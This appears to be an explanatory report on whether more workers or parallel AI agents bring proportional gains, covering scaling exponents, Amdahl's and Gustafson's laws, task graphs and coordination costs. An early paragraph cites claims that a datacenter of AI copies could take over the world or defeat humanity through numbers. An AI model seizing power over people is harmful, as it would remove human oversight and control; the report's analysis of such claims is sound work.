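# Do more workers or more parallel computation bring a proportional advantage in production and conflict?

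## The question and how to measure returns to numbers

Returns to numbers are what a group gains in output or strength as it grows, such as how much more a factory makes with twice the staff, how much faster a calculation runs on ten processors than on one, or how much likelier an army is to win with 50% more soldiers. The simplest guess is that these returns are proportional, so a thousand times the workers produce a thousand times the result. There is good reason to expect this for ordinary goods when all inputs grow together. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that anyone who doubles all the labour, capital and land in production can at least do the same things twice. This reasoning doesn't apply if only the workers double while the machines and land stay the same. It also doesn't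 apply to research, because a second copy of a paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing.

Human workforces grow slowly. The International Labour Organization projected that employment would grow in 2026 by 0.5 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 3.1 per cent in low-income ones, according to Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*. At 3.1 per cent a year, a workforce would take about 226 years to grow a thousandfold. AI systems are software, so anyone with the model and enough computer chips can run another copy. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* notes that nobody can double the human population in a year, but companies can double their stock of AI chips.

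Estimates of how fast an AI workforce could grow vary considerably. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the highest estimate here by multiplying two trends. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year, so the AI population could grow about 25 times a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The tenfold figure relies on prices, though, which can fall through competition as well as efficiency. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives a lower figure, a little more than threefold a year, for growth in the number of models that fit on a given set of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a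 year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. Even at 4.6 times a year, a thousandfold increase takes only about four and a half years, compared with a little over two years at 25 times.

Whether such growth can last that long is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. One company's stock can grow faster than the world's only until it holds most of the world's chips, and spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching a trillion dollars a year.

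Some large claims about AI depend partly on how much advantage additional copies bring, which people can measure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to. The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI systems no more able than people could defeat humanity through numbers and resources. In *The Duplicator*, a thought experiment on Cold Takes, he imagines a world in which people can copy themselves and concludes that economic growth there could be unprecedented.

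### The scaling exponent

Suppose that output Y depends on the number of workers N in this way:

Y = c × N^a

Here *c* is the output of a single worker and *a* is the scaling exponent. Multiplying the number of workers by *k* multiplies output by *k*^*a*, so a 1 per cent increase in workers raises output by about *a* per cent. Returns are proportional when *a* is 1. They are sublinear when *a* is below 1, meaning each extra worker adds less output than the one before, and superlinear when *a* is above 1, meaning each adds more.

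| Scaling exponent | Output from 2 times the workers | Output from 10 times | Output from 1,000 times | Workers needed for 1,000 times the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | 16 times | about 4,000 times | about 320 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 1.6 times | 5 times | about 126 times | about 19,000 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | about 16 times | about 32 million times |

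The differences are small in the column for a doubling, but they grow with scale. With an exponent of 0.7, doubling a team produces about 60 per cent more work, but making it a thousand times larger produces only about one-eighth of what proportional returns would give.

The exponent estimated from data is the logarithm of the output ratio divided by the logarithm of the ratio of workers. If ten times the workers produce five times the output, the exponent is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. Small errors in the exponent matter a lot at large scale. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.8, doubling the workers raises output by 62 and 74 per cent respectively, a difference that a noisy experiment could easily miss. A thousandfold increase in workers multiplies output by 126 and 251.

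The exponent may also change as numbers grow. If the first tenfold increase in a project's staff multiplies output by 5, the next by 2 and the third by 1.1, then a thousand times the staff produces 11 times the output. Extrapolating from the first step alone would have predicted 125 times. Trammell objects to the standard economic models of research because they assume that every doubling of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, without end. His counterexample is a robot factory where engineers are trying to make the robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. An exponent is safe to use only over the range of numbers where somebody has measured it, and nobody has measured it for AI workforces a thousand times larger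 than today's.

### Four results that the same workers can bring

The exponent in the formula depends on what "output" means. Output can be how much sooner added workers finish a fixed task (speed-up), how many more tasks of the same kind they finish per day (throughput), whether they can solve a task that was too hard before, or whether they beat an opponent.

A haulage firm has one truck, whose driver needs ten hours to carry a load between two cities. The firm buys 99 more trucks and hires 99 more drivers. It now delivers a hundred loads in ten hours instead of one, so throughput has risen a hundredfold and the exponent is 1. A customer waiting for one particular crate still waits ten hours, so the exponent is 0 when measured as speed-up on that crate. The larger fleet also can't move an electrical transformer too heavy for any of its trucks, unless the transformer can be taken apart.

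Suppose a rival firm with 99 trucks bids for the same exclusive contract. If the customer chooses the firm that can deliver more loads a day, one extra truck, an advantage of about 1 per cent, wins the whole contract. If the customer chooses the firm that can deliver a single load sooner, a thousand extra trucks do not improve the bid. Depending on how the winner is chosen, a contest can therefore reward numbers far more than proportionally or not at all.

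People easily confuse these measures when they argue about AI. Amodei writes that millions of copies of a powerful model could work independently on unrelated tasks or all work together as human colleagues do. Independent work is like the haulage firm's hundred loads, and its returns could plausibly be close to proportional as long as customers have enough separate tasks. Joint work on one project is much closer to the single crate. Showing that a company can run a million copies at once supports the claim about independent work but leaves open how much a joint project would gain from them.

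### AI agents, tokens and the cost of a copy

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens, often a short word or part of a longer one. An AI agent is a running copy of such a model that takes actions with tools toward a goal. It might search the web, edit a file or run a program, then use the result to choose its next step. Amodei describes an AI that receives a task of hours, days or weeks and carries it out as a capable employee would, asking for clarification when needed. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, February 2026) describes a new feature of Anthropic's coding tool in which a lead agent hands parts of a job to other agents that work in parallel. Previously, a single agent worked through the job step by step.

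Copying an AI model costs very little compared with creating it, but running each copy costs money because every token takes computation. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in late 2025, needed between 100 billion and 600 billion arithmetic operations per token. A second agent working alongside the first produces its own tokens and needs its own share of the chips. The size of a company's AI workforce is therefore the number of tokens its chips can produce in a day divided by the number that make up one worker's day of work.

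Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI as of September 2025, dividing a capacity of about 19 trillion tokens a day by the number of tokens equivalent to one person's working day. It estimated the second number in two ways. A person thinking at about 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through some 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's capacity equal to about 80 million workers. Alternatively, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's capacity equals between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the approaches gave a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

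That range spans a factor of 750, and it covers only the tasks that the model could do. The unit also measures throughput, which is how many separate hours of work the chips could supply in a day, not how well 7 million agents would do on one project. Firms still want such workers because the hour of debugging that cost $50 to $100 from an engineer cost $1 to $10 from GPT-5.

More recently, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues also estimated that once AI did all of the research, efficiency gains at the present pace would increase the AI workforce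 a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much.

### Speed, number and quality

More workers, faster workers and better workers are different advantages, but forecasts of powerful AI usually combine them. For example, Chan and colleagues recall an old prediction that AI systems would "outnumber, outpace, and outperform humans".

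The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any present thinking system across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*). Returns to numbers concern the collective kind, which does best on work that can be split into parts.

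For most thinking tasks, ten times the speed is worth more than ten times the number. A mind that runs ten times as fast finishes each task in a tenth of the time, so it also finishes ten times as many. Ten minds at ordinary speed can finish as many tasks, but they finish a single task as quickly only if it divides cleanly into ten. Speed helps less when a fast mind has to wait for a laboratory or for slow software, a limit that Amodei allows for. A group of different people also brings different ideas, which one fast mind may lack. AI copies benefit less from this than people do, because copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

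Amodei's country of geniuses shows how treating number and speed as one quantity can mislead. He supposes millions of copies of an AI model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. On separate tasks the two multiply, so a million copies do the work of 10 million to 100 million people. But if a task would take a person eight hours of reasoning in which every step depends on the last, the million copies finish it in about 5 to 48 minutes. All of that gain comes from speed, since one copy alone would finish just as quickly.

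Quality is harder to put on the same scale as numbers. The usual economic model of research adds up researchers in units of efficiency, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He reasonably finds that implausible. His own model separates efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more work on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability gains, which widen the set of tasks that AI can perform at all. He likens efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. Neither kind of gain can replace the other in the model, because it assumes that research needs many different tasks done together and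 that computing power spent on a task beyond the AI's ability produces nothing. Real tasks are probably less clear-cut, since a weak worker may occasionally succeed by luck, and many tries then help.

Developers can choose between these advantages, because the same computing power can run more copies, a smarter model, or the same model for longer on each problem. Forethought argues that a group of smarter AIs will often achieve far more than a group of older ones twice its size, and notes that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. Users seem to agree, since they mostly run models close to the best available when they could run many more copies of an older one. The returns to numbers are therefore hard to observe in AI, because a company that has ten times the agents this year usually has better agents too. Measuring what the numbers contributed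 requires a comparison that holds the model and its speed fixed.

### From numbers to victory

Turning a larger headcount into victory takes several steps. Somebody has to split the work into parts that people or agents can do at the same time, and then coordinate them. The workers also need machines, materials, data and time, which do not automatically increase with the number of workers. In research, they must avoid duplicating each other's discoveries. Economists call the loss from this duplication the parallelization penalty and usually represent it with a scaling exponent, lambda, below 1. Chan and colleagues list similar obstacles for automated AI research: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. Whatever strength remains after these losses must still overcome the opponent's strength.

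If strength grows as a power of numbers, and the odds of winning grow as a power of the ratio of strengths, the exponents multiply. Suppose the first exponent is 0.4 and the second is 2. The odds then grow as the ratio of numbers to the power 0.8. A side with a thousandfold advantage in numbers is 16 times as strong and has odds of about 250 to 1, or a 99.6 per cent chance of victory. Raising the first exponent to 0.7 would increase the odds to nearly 16,000 to 1, but the chance of victory would barely rise. The exponent matters more at a threefold advantage in numbers, where the chance of winning is about 71 per cent with 0.4 and 82 per cent with 0.7. A far larger force can thus be almost certain to win despite steeply diminishing returns in production, provided that the odds rise as sharply with relative strength as they do here.

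## How far a task can be split into parts done at the same time

Adding workers helps less when parts of a task have to wait for other parts. Computer scientists represent this with a task graph, in which each step is a point, with arrows to the steps that need its result. Two quantities largely determine how much extra workers can help. The work, *W*, is the time one worker would need to do every step. The critical path, *L*, is the time taken by the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Lecturers at Princeton give the example of a program with a work of 5 steps and a critical path of 4. Even with unlimited processors, it runs only 1.25 times as fast as it would on one.

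For a larger example, suppose a firm wants to translate a manual. Someone first spends an hour listing the technical terms. Each of the six chapters then takes two hours to translate, editing them for consistency takes two hours, and the index takes one. The work is 1 + 12 + 2 + 1 = 16 hours. The longest chain is the term list, any one chapter, the edit and the index, so the critical path is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 hours. Two translators would take three chapters each and finish the job in 1 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 10 hours.

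| Workers | Work divided by workers | Finishing time | Brent's bound | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 1 |
| 2 | 8 hours | 10 hours | 11 hours | 1.6 |
| 3 | 5.3 hours | 8 hours | 9.3 hours | 2 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8.5 hours | 2 |
| 6 | 2.7 hours | 6 hours | 7.7 hours | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | about 1 minute | 6 hours | 6.01 hours | 2.7 |

The fourth translator makes no difference because six chapters still take four people two rounds. From the seventh onwards, nobody has anything to add.

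No team of *N* workers can finish sooner than *W*/*N*, and no team can finish sooner than *L*. Brent's bound gives a limit in the other direction. As long as nobody stands idle while a step is ready to start, the finishing time *T* satisfies

T ≤ (W − L)/N + L

To see why, suppose the work is divided into one-hour steps. In any hour when some workers are idle, there are fewer ready steps than workers, so every ready step gets done and the longest remaining chain gets an hour shorter. There can be at most *L* such hours. If there are *I* of them, they use up at least *I* hours of work, leaving at most (*W* − *I*)/*N* hours in which every worker is busy. The total is therefore at most (*W* − *I*)/*N* + *I* hours, which is largest when *I* equals *L*. Richard Brent published a version of the result in 1974, and Kumar, in *Greedy Scheduler*, also credits work by Ronald Graham from 1968.

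Lecture notes from MIT show that a team that starts any ready step takes at most twice as long as it would with the best possible plan. They also show that the speed-up is nearly proportional to the number of workers as long as *W*/*L* is much larger than that number. For the manual, *W*/*L* is only 2.7, so no number of translators can finish more than 2.7 times as fast as one. These results assume that communication takes no time, which isn't true of real teams.

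### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that even a small amount of serial work severely limits what parallel processors can achieve. Let a share *s* of a task be serial, and let the rest divide evenly among *N* workers. If one worker needs 1 unit of time for the whole task, *N* workers need *s* for the serial part and (1 − *s*)/*N* for the rest. So

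speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With a serial fraction of 5 per cent, 1,000 workers need 0.05 + 0.95/1,000 = 0.05095 units of time, a speed-up of about 19.6. With more workers, the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/0.05 = 20. Brent's bound gives the same formula if *W* is 1 and *L* is *s*. A task whose critical path is 5 per cent of its work therefore gets at least Amdahl's speed-up, and at most 20, whatever the rest of its graph looks like.

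The scaling exponent of such a task falls as the team grows. It is 0.95 for a single worker, 0.5 for 19 workers and about 0.02 for 1,000. Doubling a team of 1,000 would save less than 1 per cent of the time.

Two decades later, a group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,021 for stress in a beam, 1,020 for surface waves and 1,016 for unstable fluid flow. The serial fractions were between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), newspaper articles suggested that the group had disproved a basic law of computing.

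Gustafson's explanation was that hardly anyone buys a bigger computer to run the same problem. Engineers with more processors use a finer grid or a more detailed model, and let the program run for about as long as before. The parallel part of the work then grows with the machine, while loading the program and other serial steps take the same time as ever. Suppose a run on *N* processors takes 1 unit of time, of which a share *s'* is serial. A single processor would need *s'* for that part and *N* × (1 − *s'*) for the rest, so

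scaled speed-up = s' + N × (1 − s') = N + (1 − N) × s'

With *s'* at 5 per cent and 1,000 processors, this is 1,000 − 999 × 0.05, or about 950.

| Workers | Speed-up on a fixed task, 5% serial for one worker | Speed-up on a growing task, 5% serial in the parallel run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 950,000 |

Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are both correct. They seem to conflict because their serial percentages are shares of different totals, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains. Gustafson's 5 per cent is a share of the time on the parallel machine, while Amdahl's percentage is a share of the time on a single processor. If the enlarged problem takes 1 unit of time on 1,000 processors, it would take 950.05 units on one. The serial part takes 0.05 units in both cases, which is only about 0.005 per cent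 of the single-processor time. With that percentage and 1,000 processors, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 950.

Amdahl's law applies when the goal is fixed and has a deadline, and a thousand workers may then be little better than a hundred. Gustafson's formula applies when the goal can grow with the number of workers, and the returns can then stay close to proportional at any size anyone has tried. But a larger problem may also have a longer critical path. In many simulations of waves or fluids, a grid ten times finer in all three directions has a thousand times as many cells and needs time steps about ten times shorter to remain stable. A thousand times as many processors can handle the extra cells, but the user waits about ten times as long because each time step starts from the result of the one before.

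### Problems that may resist splitting

The length of the critical path depends on the method, and a different method may reach the same result with a shorter path. Adding a million numbers one after another takes a chain of 999,999 additions. If workers add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, the total number of additions is the same, but the longest chain is only 20. Researchers in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, study how short any method could make the longest chain.

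P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NC is the class of problems that many processors can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size. For a problem with a million items, the square of the base-2 logarithm is only about 400. The number of processors may itself grow as a power of the size. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of all the others in turn. The P versus NC question is whether every problem in P is also in NC.

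P-complete problems are the hardest problems in P to split up. A standard example is working out the output of a network of logic gates, where each gate may need the results of earlier gates. A fast parallel method can translate any problem in P into this one. Solving even one P-complete problem quickly in parallel would therefore give a fast parallel method for every problem in P, and P would equal NC. Most theorists expect that the two classes differ. If they do, some problems in P contain chains of dependent steps that no method can shorten much.

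If P equalled NC, any calculation that one processor could feasibly do would become very fast with enough processors, though the number needed could be impractically large. If a method needs as many processors as the square of the problem's size, a million items take a trillion processors. In practice, some P-complete problems, such as evaluating a network of logic gates, can still gain a lot from more processors. In a network of 1,000 layers of 1,000 gates, the work is a million steps and the critical path is 1,000, so 1,000 processors could evaluate it 1,000 times as fast as one. If P and NC differ, P-complete problems can't be sped up almost without limit, but that doesn't rule out a thousandfold gain.

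It can also take decades to find a fast parallel method that doesn't rely on randomness. Bipartite matching is the task of pairing *n* people with *n* others, given a list of who would accept whom. In the 1980s, researchers found fast parallel methods that used random bits and succeeded only with high probability. In June 2026, Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf removed the need for randomness, which placed the problem in NC, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (2026).

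P versus NC is still open, although AI has recently settled many other questions in complexity theory. *Open No More* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026 that solved 372 open problems in mathematics. One manuscript proved that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory. Fortnow's list of the results in theoretical computer science, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), has no heading on P versus NC.

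The closest result came in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about algebraic circuits, which compute polynomials using only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof showed that one such polynomial, the permanent of a matrix, needs circuits larger than any fixed power of the matrix's size. The algebraic counterpart of P versus NC already has an answer, which is that parallel work does help. Any efficient algebraic circuit can be rearranged so that its longest chain of operations grows only as the square of the logarithm of the circuit's size, as Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. For ordinary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, nobody has proved that chains this short are insufficient even for #P, a class of counting problems at least as hard as anything in P, so nobody has proved it for a problem in P either.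 Fortnow concludes that the new proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

Opinions differ on how soon such techniques will come, although the argument is mostly about the better-known question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A proof that the answer is no would leave P versus NC open. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote after the November results that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow disagreed a week later in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. He compared pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, because there is too much to do on the way. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in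 months or days. Fortnow and the reader could both be right about the amount of work and still disagree about how much of it can be done in parallel. Centuries of research would help much more as a long sequence of discoveries than as the work of a million researchers all starting from what mathematicians know today.

### The shapes of real tasks

Searching a large archive is close to the ideal case. If a million files take a minute each and no search depends on another, the work is a million minutes and the critical path is one minute. A thousand workers finish in about 17 hours, while one worker would need nearly two years. The speedup is proportional to the number of workers until there are as many workers as files. One slow item can make the speedup less than proportional. In one of Kumar's examples, a single step takes 10 of the 16 units of work, and two processors still take 14 units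 of time.

Other tasks are shaped like a tree, with many small results feeding into fewer large ones. For example, a proof might have 1,023 lemmas (intermediate results) in ten levels, where each lemma takes a day to prove and each one above the lowest level depends on two in the level below. The total work is 1,023 days and the critical path is 10 days, so the speed-up can reach about 102. Reaching that speed-up takes 512 workers, and half of them have nothing to do after the first day.

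Mathematicians can split the work much further if they already know what each lemma will state. A proof that relies on a lemma needs only its statement, so they could start all 1,023 proofs on the same day. People or AI agents can work this way when they rewrite a known proof for a computer to check, as agents did for Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. A new proof is much harder to split this way, because mathematicians often learn which lemmas they need only when an earlier attempt fails.

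Extra workers or processors help least when each step of a task depends on the result of the one before. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making consist of such dependent steps and cannot be solved efficiently in parallel. They add that today's AI designs face fundamental limits on these problems because they rely heavily on parallel computation. The same constraint can apply to laboratory work. If a project consists of 20 three-week experiments, and each result determines what to try next, a thousand laboratories would take the same 60 weeks as one.

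A very large workforce can shorten some chains by guessing ahead. If every experiment has two possible results, other laboratories can start both possible second experiments and all four possible third ones before the first result is in. Doing ten steps at once this way takes 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 laboratories. The 20 experiments then take two rounds, or six weeks, so about a thousand times as many laboratories make the work ten times faster, and most of their results are never used. With ten possible results per experiment, 1,111 laboratories can do only four steps at once. Guessing ahead doesn't work when a step needs the physical product of the one before, such as a grown crystal or a trained AI model.

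### Simulated teams of AI agents

Much real research mixes these shapes. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulated AI agents working on task graphs that resemble a search for a better way to train an AI model. Each step tries a variant of an earlier training recipe, and some steps merge several earlier changes. The pattern of connections was fitted to two real research runs, one on language models and one on image-generation models. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers. The simulated time per step rises from 1 unit in the top layer to 10 in the deepest, because later steps generally take longer.

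The simulations compare a single agent with teams of agents. In one team of four, a coordinator starts a new agent on a ready step whenever another agent runs out of ready steps. Chai scores each run by coverage, which is the share of all steps that the agents finish, and by best score, which is the highest value among the recipes they have tried.

Leaving out random variation, a chain through all 17 layers takes 93.5 units, and all the steps together take about 3,050. By Brent's bound, four agents with no coordination overhead could finish the whole graph at least 3.7 times as fast as one. A hundred agents would be at least 25 times as fast and a thousand at least 31 times, but no number of agents could be 33 times as fast. So returns are almost proportional for a small team, while going from a hundred agents to a thousand adds very little.

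The best score depends more on depth. In the two real research runs, the best recipes lay 94 and 92 per cent of the way down the graph. Improvements also become rarer with depth in the simulations, where about five variants in six beat their parent near the top, but only one in three did in the deepest layer. An agent that already knew the right path could go straight down it, and adding more agents would not get it there any sooner. More agents help because none of them knows the path in advance, and a larger team can try more paths at once.

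Splitting a task among agents can also increase the total work, which Brent's bound treats as fixed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of a team of four agents that used about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore produced about half as many tokens as the single agent, and could in theory finish in half the time. Four times the workers brought a speed-up of two, a scaling exponent of 0.5, before counting any time that agents spent waiting for each other.

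## The cost of coordinating many workers

Splitting a job among several people creates work that one person would not have to do. Somebody has to teach newcomers the job, tell colleagues about changes that affect them, and fit the finished parts together. People also lose time waiting for an answer or for a file that someone else is editing. If this extra work and waiting grow faster than the number of workers, adding people can slow a job down even when it divides cleanly into parts.

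Keeping people informed is usually the part of coordination that grows fastest. If each of *n* workers has to stay in touch with every other, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five workers make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 1,000 make 499,500. Suppose each pair needs six minutes of conversation a week. Each person then spends 24 minutes talking in a team of five, nearly five hours in a team of 50, and the whole of a 40-hour week in a team of 401. The team gets the most done with about 200 members, who spend half their time talking and together do as much work as 100 people who don't need these conversations.

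### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. His book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) contains the best-known warning about adding people: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, but his reasons for the warning show when it is likely to hold.

Managers often measure jobs in person-months, which treats six people working for two months as equal to two people working for six. Brooks accepts that exchange for reaping wheat or picking cotton, where the workers don't need to communicate. Software is different because its parts depend on each other. Training effort grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, while the number of pairs of workers who may need to communicate grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Testing and debugging also have to happen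 largely in sequence, and they took up half the schedule in most of the projects he examined.

In his example, three programmers have four months for a job of 12 person-months, but the first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. If that was the only bad estimate, 9 person-months of work remain, and the three would finish at the end of the fifth month. The manager hires two more people to try to meet the deadline. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them, while the other two do 2 person-months of work, which leaves 7. Five trained people could do that in 1.4 months, so the project would finish after about 4.4 months, which is late but sooner than without the new hires.

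Brooks nevertheless concludes that the product is just as late as if nobody had joined, because dividing three parts into five wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. For the new people to bring no gain, those losses have to reach 3 person-months, a third of the work that remained. Losses that large are plausible for tightly connected software near its deadline, but much less so for a project with two years to run or one where the newcomers can take over a separate part.

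### The Universal Scalability Law

Computers that share data have a similar problem. The performance analyst Neil Gunther extended Amdahl's law in 1993 to cover systems in which the overhead of an added unit exceeds the work it does, as *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) explains. His Universal Scalability Law gives the throughput of *N* workers as a multiple of one worker's:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

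The numerator, *N*, is what the workers would produce if they never got in each other's way. The term *a*(*N* − 1) represents contention, the time workers lose waiting for something only one of them can use at once, such as a locked file or a manager's signature. The term *bN*(*N* − 1) represents the extra work of keeping everyone's copy of shared information consistent, which grows in proportion to the number of pairs of workers, *N*(*N* − 1)/2. When *b* is 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of *a*. When *a* and *b* are both 0, returns are proportional, and *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) lists parallel text search as an example.

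With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.0001, the formula gives these results:

| Workers | Contention term | Consistency term | Output, relative to one worker | Output if *b* were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.009 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 4.8 | 0.93 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 300 | 15 | 9 | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 6.6 | 19.6 |

Output is highest when *N* is the square root of (1 − *a*)/*b*, according to *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores* (2011). Here that is about 97 workers, who produce about 14 times as much as one. A thousand workers produce only 6.6 times as much as one, less than ten workers produce.

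A small trial would show almost no sign of this fall. With ten workers, the consistency term lowers output by less than 1 per cent, too little to notice in most measurements, but with a thousand it makes up two-thirds of the denominator. Analysts estimate *a* and *b* by fitting the formula to measured throughput, so an estimate of *b* from small systems can be badly wrong for large ones.

Gunther developed the formula for computers, and applying it to people is only an analogy. The fall in output also depends on the assumption that every worker must stay consistent with every other. Without that assumption, output may level off instead.

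### Pulling on a rope

Groups can also lose output because their members try less hard. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. *The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) gives the results as a German psychologist reported them in 1927. Each member of a pair pulled 93 per cent as hard as a person alone, each member of a trio 85 per cent and each member of a group of eight 49 per cent. Eight people therefore pulled about 3.9 times as hard as one, a scaling exponent of about 0.66.

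Since little was known about Ringelmann's procedure, Ingham and colleagues built a wooden frame with six pulling positions, footrests to stop people slipping, and an electronic gauge. They tested 102 male students in 17 groups of six. Every student pulled alone and in groups of each size up to six, in random order. The average pull per student fell to 91 per cent of the solo level in pairs and 82 per cent in trios, then changed little, reaching 78 per cent in groups of six. Six students together pulled about 4.7 times as hard as one, which corresponds to total pull growing as group size to the power of about 0.86.

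People in a group may pull less hard, or they may pull at slightly different moments and angles. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a second experiment in which each student pulled alone. He stood blindfolded at the front of the rope while up to five helpers behind him made sounds of exertion and swayed the rope without adding to the pull. The 36 students whose results counted pulled at 85 per cent when they believed they were in a trio and 86 per cent when they believed they were in a group of six.

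Poor coordination can't have caused this drop, because there was nobody to coordinate with. Comparing the experiments suggests that real groups of six lost about 14 of their 22 percentage points to lower motivation and about 8 to poor coordination. The split is rough because the experiments used different students. Rope pulling is also easy to coordinate, since it requires no training and there are no parts to merge, so poor coordination probably causes larger losses in most skilled work.

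### Measuring software teams

Software companies must estimate coordination costs before quoting a price. COCOMO, a cost model that the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981, estimates effort in person-months as a constant times the program's length raised to a power. The power is 1.05 for small teams on familiar work, 1.12 for intermediate projects, and 1.20 for programs under tight constraints, such as those that control hardware. Because these powers are above 1, effort grows faster than program length.

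The scaling exponent in this report relates output to effort, while Boehm's power relates effort to output, so the exponent is 1 divided by his power, or about 0.95, 0.89 and 0.83. With the lowest exponent, a thousand times the effort produces a program about 316 times as long. But person-months combine people and time, so the model doesn't isolate the effect of a larger team. Each line may also be harder to write in a long program, regardless of who writes it.

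Later evidence on commercial projects is mixed. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) reports that Lavazza and colleagues studied an industry database and in most cases found no statistically reliable evidence that project size affected efficiency. Larger projects were less efficient in the older programming language PL/I and more efficient in Java and Visual Basic.

Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and offer to improve, can be measured in more detail because websites such as GitHub record every change. Two research groups at ETH Zurich used these records and reached opposite conclusions.

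Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?*, found that output grew more than proportionally with the number of developers. They divided the history of 164 software projects into five-day windows and compared the number of commits (saved sets of changes) with the number of developers active in the same window. On average, output grew as about the 4/3 power of the number of active developers, so doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5. They suggested that one developer's contribution may prompt others to respond, or that a larger group may simply be more likely to include one of the few people who contribute enormous amounts.

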